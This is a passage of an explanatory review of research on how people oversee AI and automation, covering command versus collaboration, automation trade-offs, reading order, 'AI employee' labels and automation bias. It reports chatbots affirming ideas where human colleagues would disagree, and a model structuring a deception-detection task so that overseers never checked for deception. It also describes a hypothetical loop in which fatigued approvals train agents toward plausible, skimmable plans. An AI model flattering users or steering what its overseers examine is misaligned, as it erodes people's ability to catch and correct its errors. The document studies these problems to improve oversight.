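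The robot lost health points whenever it moved, used its sensors or sent data, so it couldn't search everywhere. Each team had to decide which rooms to visit, in what order, and whether the robot's photographs showed treasure. Teams earned points for correct identifications and lost points for incorrect ones.

With "Robot Mary", the person made all of these decisions and the robot obeyed. With "Robot Fiona", the person and the robot each drew up a travel plan. If the plans conflicted, the robot displayed its own, with buttons to agree, disagree or ask why. In one game, a participant asked why, learned that the robot's route had a lower cost than theirs, and agreed to it. The person and the robot also had to agree on what each photograph showed before submitting a guess.

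Azhar and Sklar tested the differences with an F statistic, which compares the gap between the two robots with the ordinary variation among games or answers. Values above about 6.9 were significant at the 1% level.

| Measure | Collaborative robot compared with commanded robot | F |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent planning | Longer | 55.33 |
| Time spent carrying out the plan | Shorter | 24.25 |
| Distance travelled | Shorter | 27.32 |
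| Game score | Higher | 15.02 |
| Trust in the robot | Higher | 52.50 |
| Ease of collaboration | Higher | 18.47 |
| Understanding of the task | Higher | 21.36 |
| Perceived success | No significant difference | 4.31 |
| Effort of communicating | No significant difference | 0.71 |
| Mental demand | No significant difference | 0.18 |

The F values show that the differences are unlikely to be due to chance, but not how large they are in points or seconds. The trust result is also less certain than it looks, because the analysis treated 360 answers from 60 people as if they were independent. Still, collaboration did better on every measure of performance except planning time, and most participants preferred it even for simple tasks. It also didn't feel like more work, although Azhar and Sklar had expected it to.

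The result is good evidence that this collaborative robot helped people play the game. It is much weaker evidence that the collaborative stance was the reason, because the robot also provided more information. It calculated an efficient route and compared its efficiency with that of the person's route. People who commanded the other robot planned from a map, without coordinates or distance estimates. A commanded robot that showed how efficient each route was might have closed much of the gap without sharing any decisions.

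Azhar and Sklar also didn't measure whether people caught the robot's errors. The score penalised wrong guesses about treasure, but the researchers planted no faults in the robot's plans. Since the robot was good at planning routes, someone who clicked "agree" every time would probably have done well. Higher trust was reasonable in this game, but we can't tell whether the same people would have rejected a bad route. They could ask the robot for its reason, which was that one route was more efficient than another, but this would hardly have helped them if the robot had miscalculated.

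The robot also followed the person's plan if the person still disagreed after hearing its reason, partly because the law holds people responsible for what robots do. So the experiment tested human command, with the robot as a well-informed adviser, as much as a partnership of equals.

In *Evaluation of supervisory vs. peer-peer interaction with human-robot teams*, Marble, Bruemmer and colleagues (2004) had people carry out a search-and-rescue exercise with a robot at each of its levels of autonomy. The system supported novices and experts equally well in staying aware of the situation and detecting targets. This result doesn't show whether peers oversee a robot better than supervisors do, because it compares novices with experts and concerns detecting search targets, not the robot's mistakes. The study's more useful finding is that a robot can easily cancel out the benefits of shared control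 by acting on its own initiative. Marble and colleagues conclude that people working with a robot as a peer have to understand why it takes the initiative and what will follow.

### Better work and better oversight

Experiments with generative AI are much larger, but most measure the quality of what people and AI produce together. The best known, *The Cybernetic Teammate*, published in Organization Science, reports a 2024 experiment with 791 professionals at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble. They worked on real product problems from their own business units, alone or in pairs, with or without a chatbot built on GPT-4. Experts then rated the proposals without knowing which condition each came from.

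Compared with people working alone without AI, pairs without AI scored 0.24 standard deviations higher, individuals with AI 0.37 higher, and pairs with AI 0.39 higher. One person with a chatbot did about as well as two people without one. AI users also reported more enthusiasm and less frustration. But nobody planted errors in the chatbot's answers or assigned participants to command it or collaborate with it.

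Better output can even hide worse oversight. The number of errors left in a finished piece of work is

errors left = E × (1 − H)

where E is the number of errors in the draft and H is the person's hit rate. Suppose a manager's AI makes 20 errors and the manager catches half, leaving 10. A better AI, used as a partner, makes only 8, but the manager has grown less attentive and catches a quarter, leaving 6. The budget has improved although the manager now catches errors at half the old rate. If the company then changes its accounting system and the AI goes back to making 20 errors, 15 of them will survive.

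For routine work, preventing errors is often better than catching them, which is an argument for collaboration. But companies ask people to oversee AI largely because it might fail in ways that its usual record doesn't reveal. Reducing errors from 10 to six doesn't improve oversight if one of the six is a disaster that the manager used to catch.

One measure in the Procter & Gamble experiment comes closer to oversight. Participants produced five ideas, then chose one to develop. Pairs without AI picked their best idea about 50% of the time, compared with roughly 37% for people with AI and the 20% expected from choosing at random. The gap between the best and worst ideas was about the same in every condition, so a narrower spread of quality doesn't explain the difference.

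*The Cybernetic Teammate* suggests that chatbots tend to affirm ideas where human colleagues would disagree, and that people may absorb an idea less deeply when AI helped to develop it. Either effect would weaken the claim that exchanging reasons exposes errors. But the evidence is limited, because participants were choosing the best of five ideas, which differs from finding a mistake, and they may not have used AI to choose. AI users were also less likely than the control group to expect their proposal to rank in the top 10%, so they weren't simply overconfident.

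People with access to an AI partner use it in different ways. Many participants kept more than three-quarters of the AI's sentences in their final proposals, while some kept none and apparently used the chatbot to brainstorm or test ideas.

### What people do with an AI partner

The MindMeld experiment, reported in Ju and Aral's *Collaborating with AI Agents* (2025), shows this in more detail. It paired 2,234 people with either another person or an AI agent to make advertisements for a think tank's report. The sessions ran in October 2024 and used OpenAI's GPT-4o. Both partners could chat, write, edit the text and choose images in a shared workspace. The AI could do everything a person could except submit the finished advertisement.

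Nobody told participants whether their partner was a person or an AI, but 94.5% of those with an AI identified it correctly. People with an AI sent 56% more messages than people with human partners and made 73% fewer direct edits to the text. They also left 58% of the writing to their partner, whereas the average in human pairs is necessarily 50%. They tended to make requests, such as for an image of a professional at a desk, while people with human partners were more likely to negotiate, for instance over whether to use blue or green. After people praised the AI's work, its share of the writing rose by 6.6 percentage points within a few minutes.

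Ju and Aral built a workspace for collaboration, but many people used it to give orders. People working with an AI each produced 50% more advertisements than people without one, with better text but worse images. The two groups' advertisements performed about equally well when they ran on the social media platform X.

In Ju and Aral's experiment, people with an AI partner did less of the work by hand, which counts against the premise that collaborators keep their knowledge fresh by doing part of it. But editing less doesn't prove that they checked less. Someone who reads a headline and tells the AI to shorten it has checked the headline without editing it. Ju and Aral didn't measure whether people noticed mistakes, so the experiment doesn't show how carefully they read the AI's work. It also compared AI partners with human partners, not with AI that people commanded.

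The design of the partnership can change that division. In *Partnering with Generative AI* (Maier, Schneider and Feuerriegel, 2025), 486 people developed ideas with a language model that either rewrote their ideas or offered questions and suggestions. Rewriting improved quality substantially but made the ideas less varied and left people feeling less ownership of them. Questions and suggestions also improved quality, without either drawback. In *DocuTeam* (2026), people who could attach discussions with AI agents to specific parts of a document added or changed about 449 words in their final drafts, compared with 323 in the baseline condition, and found the AI's ideas easier to apply.

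These designs keep people actively involved in the work, as the case for collaboration requires. But a person can rewrite half a document without correcting its one false figure. A strong sense of ownership might make people more careful with the text or more reluctant to find fault with it. Sharing the job can also lead to social loafing.

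## The case that how checking is organised matters more than stance

The two budget managers check the AI's work in the same way, though they differ in almost everything else. Both see the AI's maintenance figure before working out their own, and neither has the contract in front of them. According to a third position, either could miss the mistake because of this, and it matters little whether they treat the AI as a tool or a partner.

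Suppose the company had an accountant list every contract in the contracts folder that ends next year before anyone opened the AI's draft. Comparing the list with the draft would expose the error in a minute, whichever manager did it. People who hold the third position say oversight depends on how much of the work the machine does, who forms a judgement first, and whether the person sees independent evidence.

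### Why a human in the loop may not be enough

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. The evidence suggests that people can't do the job these policies give them. Green argues that the policies also create a false sense of security by making faulty algorithms look acceptable, because agencies and vendors can point to the official who signs off instead of fixing the algorithm.

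He wants institutions to take responsibility instead. An agency would have to justify using the algorithm at all and show evidence that its proposed human oversight works. The public would review that case before the agency could go ahead. By this standard, the finance department couldn't count a manager's signature as a safeguard until it had planted expired contracts in draft budgets and shown that managers find them.

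Policymakers in the United States still favour the simpler answer of keeping a human in the loop. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, describes this as quickly becoming the default safeguard for AI in government.

Mitchell and colleagues extend the worry to agents and argue that, over time, "oversight degrades the overseer." Someone who uses an agent has to do their own work and also supervise the agent, which produces plans and actions faster than anyone can review them. The user approves more with less thought and gets less practice at the underlying work.

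They also describe how tired overseers could make the AI worse. A tired user approves a plan because it reads well, and the developer counts the approval as a success when training the next version. That version learns to produce confident plans that are easy to skim, and users examine them even less. Mitchell and colleagues present this as a potential feedback loop and don't show that it has happened in any particular product.

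Their paper is a position paper with no new experiment. Much of its evidence of declining skill comes from people who used AI to write or think, or from developers describing how dull supervision has become. This evidence is relevant because the users of agents also oversee them, but it doesn't separate the effects of overseeing from the effects of no longer doing the work. The remedy depends on the cause. Regular work without AI should help people who are out of practice, while breaks and rotation should help people worn down by approving agents' actions.

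Mitchell and colleagues recommend both, along with interface changes such as prompts that make users reflect. They also recommend planting known errors to test overseers, and not assigning oversight to anyone who benefits from an approval. A company could do all of this whether its staff command their agents or collaborate with them.

Some people expect users to adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns documents for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user must authorise. This difference makes overseeing an agent harder, but people may still be able to learn to do it.

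### How much the machine does

Researchers use the term "degree of automation" for how much a machine does across the four stages of automation: gathering information, analysing it, deciding and acting. The degree rises when a machine takes on a later stage or does more within the same one. A budget system that only collects invoices has a low degree of automation. The degree is higher if the system also projects next year's costs, higher still if it chooses every figure, and highest if it also pays the suppliers. The scale gives only a rough order and can't rank a system that does a lot of analysis against one that does little analysis but recommends a decision.

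Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, describe the lumberjack effect, a trade-off named after the idea that taller trees fall harder. More automation improves results and reduces workload while it works, but when it fails, people who had more of it do worse.

Their evidence is a meta-analysis of 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. It used a rank correlation called Kendall's tau, which, leaving ties aside, is

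τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

C is the number of pairs in which the more automated system scored higher, and D is the number in which it scored lower. A value of +1 means every increase in automation raised the score, and −1 means every increase lowered it.

The average correlation was +0.51 with performance while the automation worked, −0.34 with performance after it broke down, and −0.29 with situation awareness, meaning people's grasp of what was going on. The trade-off was much sharper when the machine went from analysing information to choosing what to do. In the experiments that made this change, of which there were at most six, the correlation with performance after a breakdown was −0.90. A likely reason is that people who have to choose an action themselves must keep track of the situation to do so.

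This is good evidence that the division of work matters, but in the performance figures "failure" meant only that the automation stopped and people had to do the task by hand. For the manager, that would be like losing the AI system the day before the budget was due, which is a different problem from noticing one wrong line in a tidy draft. The awareness measure comes closer to error detection because it counted cases in which people followed bad advice without noticing, but its results were mixed. Awareness fell with more automation in five studies, didn't change in four and rose in two.

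Most of the participants were students, and Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, doubted that the pattern would hold for experts doing complex jobs. They tested licensed nuclear crews on realistic procedures in a full-scale control-room simulator, with varying degrees of automation. The crews' awareness rose with automation, and the expected effects on workload and on performance during failures didn't appear. Jamieson and Skraaning had argued earlier that simple and complex systems differ in kind, so designers can't safely extrapolate from one to the other.

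Wickens and colleagues replied that the experiment hadn't tested their claim. The automation, a computerised system that guided crews through procedures, never failed. The failure was a valve in the plant that didn't close. More help from a working assistant might well make a stuck valve easier to deal with, but that isn't evidence of whether crews would notice if the assistant gave them a wrong step.

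They also objected to the awareness measure. It tested whether operators knew which readings were important, but an operator can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open. Eight crews in each condition were too few to rule out a real effect on failures. The crews' own ratings also suggested they felt further out of the loop with more automation.

The objection about the valve seems decisive for human oversight, because oversight is about catching the machine's errors. But it doesn't make up for the small number of experts in the meta-analysis. Wickens and colleagues accept that nobody yet knows how well the pattern applies to complex work.

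### What the reviewer sees

Two AI systems can do the same amount of work but show the reviewer different things. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) reports a Google DeepMind test of how this difference affects reviewers. People judged whether sentences written by Google's Gemini models were accurate, after an AI fact-checker had searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned about each claim and reached a verdict. Of ten separate groups, averaging 72 people each, one worked without the fact-checker's output and the others saw different parts of it.

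The main analysis covered 280 sentences that the fact-checker was unsure about, since a company would most want a person to check those. The table shows how often people judged them correctly.

| What people saw | Fact-checker right | Fact-checker wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Those plus reasoning and a verdict | 86% | Significantly worse than with no help |

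Search results and quotations helped people when the AI fact-checker was right and did no harm when it was wrong. Adding its reasoning and verdict helped more when it was right but misled people when it was wrong, so overall the addition brought no significant improvement. Showing a verdict alone, or reasoning without a verdict, did no significant harm. People who saw opposing arguments for "accurate" and "inaccurate" didn't over-rely on the AI, but they did no better than people without help and may have ignored it.

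This is awkward for the collaborative stance, which relies on exchanging reasons to expose errors. Jain and colleagues didn't let anyone question the fact-checker, so their result is about reading a finished argument, not having a conversation. But when someone asks a chatbot to explain a figure, its answer usually justifies the figure, so the person again sees the reasoning and the verdict together.

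The best arrangement also changed with practice. By a later round, people from the same pool had raised their unassisted accuracy on the full set of sentences from 75.1% to 82.7%. The quotations no longer helped them on the difficult sentences, and the full output, with its verdict and confidence score, made them less accurate than they were without help.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) reports a broader experiment, also led by Jain. The experiment used 122 questions on which OpenAI's GPT-5-mini was least confident, ranging from reading comprehension to spotting a deceptive AI assistant. Some people saw the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. Others saw the question split into subtasks and answered the ones the model was unsure about. The model then combined everything into a final answer.

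| Condition | Correct when the model was right | Correct when the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI help | 43.5% | 19.3% |
| Model's top two answers | 60.9% | 24.6% |
| Subtasks | 35.8% | 20.5% |

Seeing the model's top two answers raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points when the model was right and by 5.3 points when it was wrong, though the smaller gain could easily be chance. On the questions the model got wrong, people still adopted one of its suggestions 61% of the time, and were then correct in 22.0% of cases (the second suggestion was sometimes right). When they rejected the suggestions, they were correct in 28.9% of cases.

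Xu and colleagues call this over-reliance, but it is milder than what happened with the fact-checker, because people did no worse on average after seeing the wrong answers than with no help. The asymmetry is also uncertain, because the two gains differ by about 12 points and the reported confidence intervals imply a margin of error of roughly 14 points either way for that difference.

The subtasks avoided the asymmetry, but only because they didn't significantly help in either case. It also isn't clear that hiding the model's answers contributed to this result. According to the paper's results section, people worked on the subtasks without seeing the model's answers, but according to its description of the interface, each subtask came with the model's proposed answer.

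The subtasks led to no correct final answers on the 17 questions about deception, though guessing yes or no would have got about half of them right. People were supposed to decide whether an AI assistant was behaving suspiciously, but the model divided the conversations by topic. It produced subtasks about gardening advice, for example, but none about whether the assistant was deceiving anyone. Organising the work can therefore harm oversight as well as help it, especially when the AI chooses what its overseers should check.

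### Who judges first

A second check is most valuable when it doesn't repeat the mistakes of the first. If two reviewers miss shares m₁ and m₂ of the errors, the share that both miss is

both miss = m₁m₂ + ρ√[m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂)]

where ρ is the correlation between their misses. Suppose each misses 20%. If their misses are unrelated, ρ is 0 and only 4% of errors get past both. If ρ is 0.5, 12% do. If the second reviewer misses exactly what the first one misses, ρ is 1, and the full 20% gets through despite two signatures.

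Medical researchers have the same concern. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening*, a study of photographs of the back of the eye, points out that arbitration can correct an AI's errors only when the human readers don't share them. *Smart Lies and Sharp Eyes*, a review of AI in cancer pathology, recommends that pathologists make an independent reading before they see the AI's suggestions.

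In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026) examined what happens when AI reads mammograms first. Four radiologists each reviewed mammograms from 220 women, with 95 cancers among them. Before deciding, they saw the marks of a first reader, either another radiologist or a commercial AI. The AI was about as sensitive as the human first readers but raised more false alarms, correctly clearing 71.5% of healthy breasts compared with their 84.5%.

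The final decision was correct for 85.0% of breasts when a human had read first and 80.8% when the AI had. At the cancer rate of an ordinary screening programme, the researchers estimate that 208 women per 1,000 would be recalled for further tests if the AI read first, compared with 168 if a human did. The second radiologist could reject any mark, but this didn't fully make up for a worse first reading.

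However, the radiologists did not simply defer to the AI. When Sossavi and colleagues compared first readings that were equally right or wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high after an AI reading. The radiologists may have been more suspicious of the AI, or its mistakes may have been easier to spot. They rejected 63% of its false alarms about large, harmless calcium deposits but only 21% of those about benign masses. The study was small, and one author works for the company that makes the AI.

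A radiologist always read second in that study, so it can't show what happens when the person judges before the AI. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, by Everett, Bunning and colleagues, tested both orders with 70 clinicians. The clinicians gave a diagnosis either before or after an AI gave its own, and the AI then summarised where the two agreed and disagreed. The clinicians' accuracy was 85% when the AI went first, 82% when it went second and 75% with traditional resources.

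The two orders were similarly accurate, but going second made the AI less independent. According to The Brighter Side of News' *Chatbots outperform doctors in diagnosing many diseases, study finds*, in a sample of 58 cases, all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses appeared in the AI's output 48% of the time when the AI went second and 3% of the time when it went first, although the researchers had told it to reason independently. So a person who goes first protects their own judgement but can bias the AI's by showing it their answer. It would be safer for both to commit to an answer before either sees the other's.

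### Whether stance decides how people check

In a screening clinic, a protocol sets who reads first and what they see. A manager alone with a chatbot has no protocol, and decides whether to estimate the maintenance cost before asking for it and whether to open the contracts folder. The manager's idea of what the AI is probably affects those decisions. If so, stance helps determine how checking is organised, which somewhat weakens the claim that organisation matters more.

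Each stance also makes some arrangements more likely. A manager who commands tends to receive a finished budget in which the AI has chosen every figure, and the meta-analysis found the most trouble when automation makes the choices. A manager who collaborates keeps making choices but hears the AI's proposals and reasons while still forming a view, so their mistakes are unlikely to be independent. Both stances are also defined partly by who decides, so the research on degree of automation is partly evidence about stance, and to that extent it favours sharing decisions.

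People can organise checking well under either stance. A commander can order the AI to list every contract with its end date and a link to the document, and to draft nothing yet. Collaborators can agree to write down their figures separately before comparing them. The official arrangement doesn't determine which stance people take either, since many people in Ju and Aral's collaborative workspace used it to give orders.

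The mammogram study includes a small test of whether anything besides workflow matters. The researchers revealed the first reader's identity to the radiologists in only half of the cases. The radiologists corrected a first reader's error in 19.1% of readings when they knew who had read first, and in 13.6% when they didn't. The procedure was otherwise the same, so it can't explain the difference. Attitude may not explain it either, because the radiologists had also received a summary of the AI's accuracy and common mistakes. When they knew that a mark came from the AI, they knew which mistakes to look for.

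A better test would randomly assign people to command an AI or collaborate with it, then let half of each group check the work however they liked and give the other half a fixed procedure. If stance affected oversight only among people who were free to choose, it would matter because of how it leads people to organise their checking. If it still had an effect under the fixed procedure, the way checking is organised couldn't be the whole explanation. None of the experiments above did this. Until someone does, organisations that can enforce a procedure have good reason to work on the procedure before stance. People working alone with an AI have nobody to enforce one, so their stance may matter much more.

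## Whether calling AI a tool, an employee or a teammate changes how closely people check it

If calling an AI budgeting system an employee changed how many mistakes managers caught, stance would matter even when the checking procedure stayed the same. Many companies already use such labels. For *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,261 managers in finance and human resources (HR). Of these, 31% said their organisation's leaders present AI as an employee or teammate, and 23% said their company lists AI agents on an organisation chart or a chart of who does which work.

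The researchers expected an employee label to weaken checking, because managers may feel that an employee, unlike a tool, should answer for its own mistakes. With an AI, that would mean holding responsible something that can't face consequences. In *Adding AI to the Org Chart?*, Krass gives the example of an organisation from the team's interviews that named its agent Kevin. When errors occur, people there ask, "Why did Kevin make a mistake?"

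### An experiment with AI "employees"

About a week after the survey, 857 of the managers came back to review documents. The analysis covers the 813 who passed an attention check. Finance managers reviewed budgets and HR managers reviewed job descriptions. Each manager had 20 minutes to review as many of five documents as possible, and all five contained deliberately planted errors.

Wiles and colleagues gave managers in the same field the same documents and randomly varied what they said about the author. They told one group that the managers had used a recently adopted AI tool to produce the documents. They told another that the author was ALEX-3, an AI employee that had joined the manager's team as a direct report six months earlier and appeared on the department's organisation chart. The last group read a similar description of Alex, a human employee.

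The main measure of accuracy was the F1 score, which combines two proportions:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

P is precision, the share of a manager's flags that mark real errors. R is recall, another name for the hit rate. If there are 20 errors and a manager raises 10 flags, seven of them correct, precision is 0.70, recall is 0.35 and the F1 score is about 0.47.

Managers could also ask for another reviewer. Nearly all did when there was no penalty for asking, so the researchers offered the choice again with a reward at stake. Managers who requested a review gained three tickets if they had caught fewer than half of the errors and lost three if they had caught more than half. Finally, managers divided 100 points of responsibility for the documents among themselves, their team, the AI system and the organisation's leaders.

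Across the whole sample, the label had no detectable effect on accuracy, on requests for review when a reward was at stake, or on how much responsibility managers took themselves. The average F1 score was 0.48 with the tool label and almost identical with the AI employee label. The margin of error was about 0.04 either way, so a large average effect is unlikely.

The result that attracted attention came from managers whose companies already list AI agents on their org charts. Each cell in the table gives the average under the tool label, then the estimated change under the AI employee label.

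| Measure | All managers | Companies without AI on charts | Companies with AI on charts |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 score | 0.48 (−0.004) | 0.49 (+0.015) | 0.44 (−0.069) |
| Asked for another review, with a reward at stake | 46% (+3 points) | 45% (−3 points) | 50% (+22 points) |
| Responsibility the manager took | 59% (−2 points) | 62% (+0.5 points) | 51% (−9 points) |
| Responsibility the manager gave the AI | 14% (+3 points) | 12% (+2 points) | 19% (+8 points) |

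In companies with AI on their org charts, labeling the AI an employee rather than a tool lowered the share of planted errors that managers caught from 37% to about 30%. It also lowered precision, the share of their flags that were real errors, from 70% to about 62%. False alarms therefore rose from roughly 16 to 18 for every 100 planted errors. If managers had only become less suspicious, they should have raised fewer false alarms, so the figures look more like less careful reading, though the fall in precision is less certain than the fall in errors caught.

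The rise in requests for review is less clearly a failure. Most managers caught fewer than half of the errors, so asking for help was usually the right choice, and in these companies the employee label made managers' requests better match how well they had done. They may have known that they hadn't checked very well. That is healthier than what Dissanayake and colleagues saw among programmers, most of whom were confident about code whose defects they had missed.

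More requests for a second review could make up for the errors missed in the first. Suppose a second reviewer independently catches 37% of whatever the first one missed. The company then catches about 49% of all errors under either label, but it pays for many more reviews with the employee label, because 72% of managers ask for one, compared with half under the tool label. If the employee label also makes the second reviewer less careful, the total falls to about 45%. Fewer managers might ask for a second review in an office where nobody rewards people for admitting that they checked badly.

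### How much weight the result can bear

The researchers assigned the labels at random but couldn't assign managers to companies. Companies with AI agents on their org charts tend to be larger, and their managers tend to be less senior. If 23% of the 813 managers came from such companies, as in the survey, that is about 190 managers, or just over 60 for each label.

Groups of that size make the estimates imprecise. The draft's figures show 90% confidence intervals, which are narrower than the usual 95%. The label's effect on F1 differed by 0.084 between the two kinds of company, with a 95% interval from about 0.01 to 0.16, so the true difference could be trivial or very large. The result for requests for review is statistically stronger, but the one for responsibility misses the usual 5% significance threshold.

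The public record doesn't show whether the researchers chose this subgroup before they saw the data. Bedard (2026), in *AI Framing and Review Behavior*, registered the experiment a few days before it began. The public entry lists the three labels and the main outcomes but doesn't mention organisation charts, and the full analysis plan is private. The researchers did ask about the charts in the earlier survey, before anyone saw a label. They also split the managers by daily AI use, industry and company size, and none of these splits showed the same pattern. This makes it less likely that the charts are just a proxy for enthusiasm about AI or for company size. But if the label had no effect in any group, at least one of four unrelated splits would still show a difference in accuracy this strong about 12% of the time.

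Managers in companies with AI on their charts were, if anything, slightly more accurate with the human employee label than with the tool label, which suggests that they don't check every employee's work less closely. This result also complicates the main estimate. The analysis assumes that the human label has the same effect in both kinds of company, so it uses managers who read about human Alex to help set the baseline for ALEX-3. Because those managers did relatively well, the drop measured against the tool label alone may be somewhat smaller than 0.07.

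*Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees*, by Kropp, Bedard and colleagues, presented the findings in Harvard Business Review. According to a summary of the article from Boston Consulting Group (BCG), a management consultancy, a study of more than 1,200 managers found that they identified 18% fewer errors when the AI was called an "employee". The summary doesn't mention that the drop in accuracy comes from a small fraction of those managers, or that there was no average effect. The draft gives a 16% fall in F1, which isn't a count of errors. The hit rate fell by about 19%, so the published 18% may be a later estimate of the fall in hit rate.

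The draft is marked preliminary, and three of its four authors work at the research institute of BCG, which advises companies on how to adopt AI. This doesn't make the result wrong, but researchers with no stake in it should repeat the experiment with enough managers from companies that have AI on their organization charts.

Even if the result holds, it provides very little evidence about whether to command an AI or collaborate with it, because nobody in the experiment reviewed a peer's work. ALEX-3 and Alex were both direct reports, and managers with the tool label were also in charge. The experiment compares command over a tool with command over a subordinate, so a company that reads it as a warning about AI "teammates" is going beyond the evidence.

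The prompts also differed in more than the label. The tool was new, while ALEX-3 had been on the team for six months, and people may check an unfamiliar system more closely. In the story, managers with the tool label had produced the drafts themselves, whereas ALEX-3's managers had received them. About a quarter of the managers with the tool label later gave the wrong answer when asked who had written the drafts, which would tend to hide any real effect.

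### Subordinates, peers and supervisors

An older experiment did include peers. In *Whose Job Is It Anyway?*, Hinds, Roberts and Jones (2004) had 292 students collect parts for a company that made remote-control devices. Each student worked with a partner who knew where the parts were and carried the bins, but couldn't open drawers or pick anything up. Written instructions described the partner as the student's subordinate, peer or supervisor. The partner was a man, a robot with a face and clothes, or the same robot in a metal box. The man also secretly operated both versions of the robot.

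The researchers built five problems into the task, such as a drawer with too few connectors of the right colour. They measured reliance by how often students consulted the partner about these problems when the partner had better information. Afterwards, students rated how responsible they felt and how much they blamed the partner for errors.

| With a robot partner | Subordinate | Peer | Supervisor |
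|---|---|---|---|
| Reliance (out of 5) | 4.51 | 4.60 | 4.41 |
| Responsibility the student felt (1 to 7) | 4.94 | 4.80 | 4.74 |
| Blame on the robot (1 to 7) | 3.13 | 3.07 | 3.83 |

The robot's status made no significant difference to how much students relied on it or how responsible they felt. But students blamed robot supervisors more for errors and gave them less credit for successes.

The robot's appearance mattered more. Students felt more responsible when they worked with the metal robot than with the one in clothes (5.02 versus 4.64). They felt most responsible when the metal robot was their subordinate (5.24), but less so when the subordinate robot wore clothes (4.62). Wiles and colleagues found a similar pattern in companies with AI on their organization charts, where people took more responsibility for the work of a subordinate machine that looked like a machine than for the work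 of one that resembled a colleague.

The experiment was a weak test of peers against subordinates, though. Students rated their own leadership at 4.54 out of 7 with a subordinate and 4.36 with a peer, so the labels hardly changed how they saw their own role. Relying on the partner was also usually sensible, because the partner knew where things were. A student could consult the robot about every problem and still be good at noticing its mistakes, but Hinds and colleagues didn't separately measure how well students noticed them.

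Across the whole experiment, how responsible students felt had almost no correlation with how much they relied on their partner (−0.06). This is a reason to doubt that feeling responsible changes behaviour.

### Whether people who give orders feel responsible

Psychologists have studied a harsher kind of command, ordering someone to hurt another person. In *Only giving orders?* (Caspar, Cleeremans and Haggard, 2018), 36 women in groups of three took turns as commander, agent and victim. The agent could press a key to give the victim a painful electric shock and earn five cents. In one condition the agent chose freely while the commander watched, and in the other the commander decided and the agent obeyed.

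The researchers measured the sense of agency, the feeling of causing an action. People tend to judge the delay between an action and its effect as shorter when they acted voluntarily, so a longer estimate suggests a weaker sense of agency. Agents who chose freely estimated the delay at 437 milliseconds on average, and agents under orders estimated it at 487. Commanders' estimates averaged 477 when they gave the orders and 475 when they only watched, so by this measure giving orders did not strengthen their sense of agency.

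But commanders still said they were responsible. They rated their responsibility at 81.5%, which wasn't significantly different from the 89% they reported when they acted freely as agents. People under orders rated theirs at 41%. Commanders also ordered slightly more shocks (31.6 out of 60) than they chose to give as agents (29.2).

In two later experiments, reported in *Commanding or Being a Simple Intermediary*, Caspar, Ioumpa and colleagues (2022) had people order shocks through either another person or a simple robot that pressed the button. In the first experiment, with 40 participants, commanders felt about equally responsible with the robot (82%) and the human (81%). In the second, with 48, they felt more responsible with the robot (86%) than with the human (76%), but their estimates of delay didn't differ between the two.

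The researchers suggest that a commander can shift some responsibility onto a human agent but not onto a machine that seems to have no intentions. If so, people should feel more responsible for an AI they see as a tool than for one they see as an employee. This supports part of the case for command, but only when the AI looks like a machine. The robot also had nothing to decide, and its commander knew exactly what each order would do. Our budget manager, however, never ordered twelve maintenance payments and may not feel responsible for a choice that the AI made alone.

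In the second experiment, participants ordered about 22.5 shocks out of 60 whether the agent was a human or a robot, even though they felt more responsible with the robot. But people who generally felt more responsible did order fewer shocks (correlation −0.39). This may be because conscientious people both feel more responsible and cause less harm, in which case making someone feel responsible wouldn't necessarily make them more careful.

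### Having to explain oneself

Wiles and colleagues propose that the employee label weakens checking by moving responsibility away from the manager. Their data can't confirm this. Managers divided up the responsibility after reviewing, so some might have blamed the AI because they suspected they had missed a lot.

Their explanation also draws on research into accountability. *Check the box!*, a study of AI in hiring, distinguishes accountability, an obligation to explain and justify one's decisions, from responsibility, a duty to complete a task. The budget manager is responsible for the budget even if nobody ever asks about it, but becomes accountable when he or she will have to explain the twelve maintenance payments to an auditor.

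Researchers have studied accountability as a remedy for automation bias since the 1990s. Automation bias leads to errors of omission, when a person misses a problem because the machine gave no warning, and errors of commission, when a person follows the machine's wrong advice. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students performed a simulated flight task, half of them with an automated aid that announced events and recommended actions. The aid failed to announce six events, and students who had it missed an average of 2.44 of them, compared with 0.18 for students without it. On six other events the aid gave a wrong instruction, and students followed it 3.92 times on average, although they knew that their gauges were always accurate and the aid wasn't.

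The aid had no human name, job title or place on an organisation chart, so a company that refuses to call its AI an employee still has to deal with automation bias.

Accountability seems to help. *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure* (Wilkins, 2019) reports that it reduced both kinds of error among people supervising automation in experiments by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick in 2000 and by Shah and Bliss in 2017. These people were monitoring the machine, so the results apply most directly to the commanding stance.

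The evidence from professional pilots is less clear. In *Automation bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots fly simulated flights in highly automated cockpits and tried to make some of them more accountable, but this had no significant effect on performance. When the researchers reanalysed the data, they found that pilots who said they felt accountable for how they used the automation made fewer errors. Burdick, Skitka and colleagues (1996), in *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias*, also link feeling accountable to less automation bias. But careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable, just as the people who felt most responsible ordered the fewest shocks. Professional pilots also know they will have to answer for a serious mistake, so an experimenter's reminder may add little. The same could be true of experienced finance managers.

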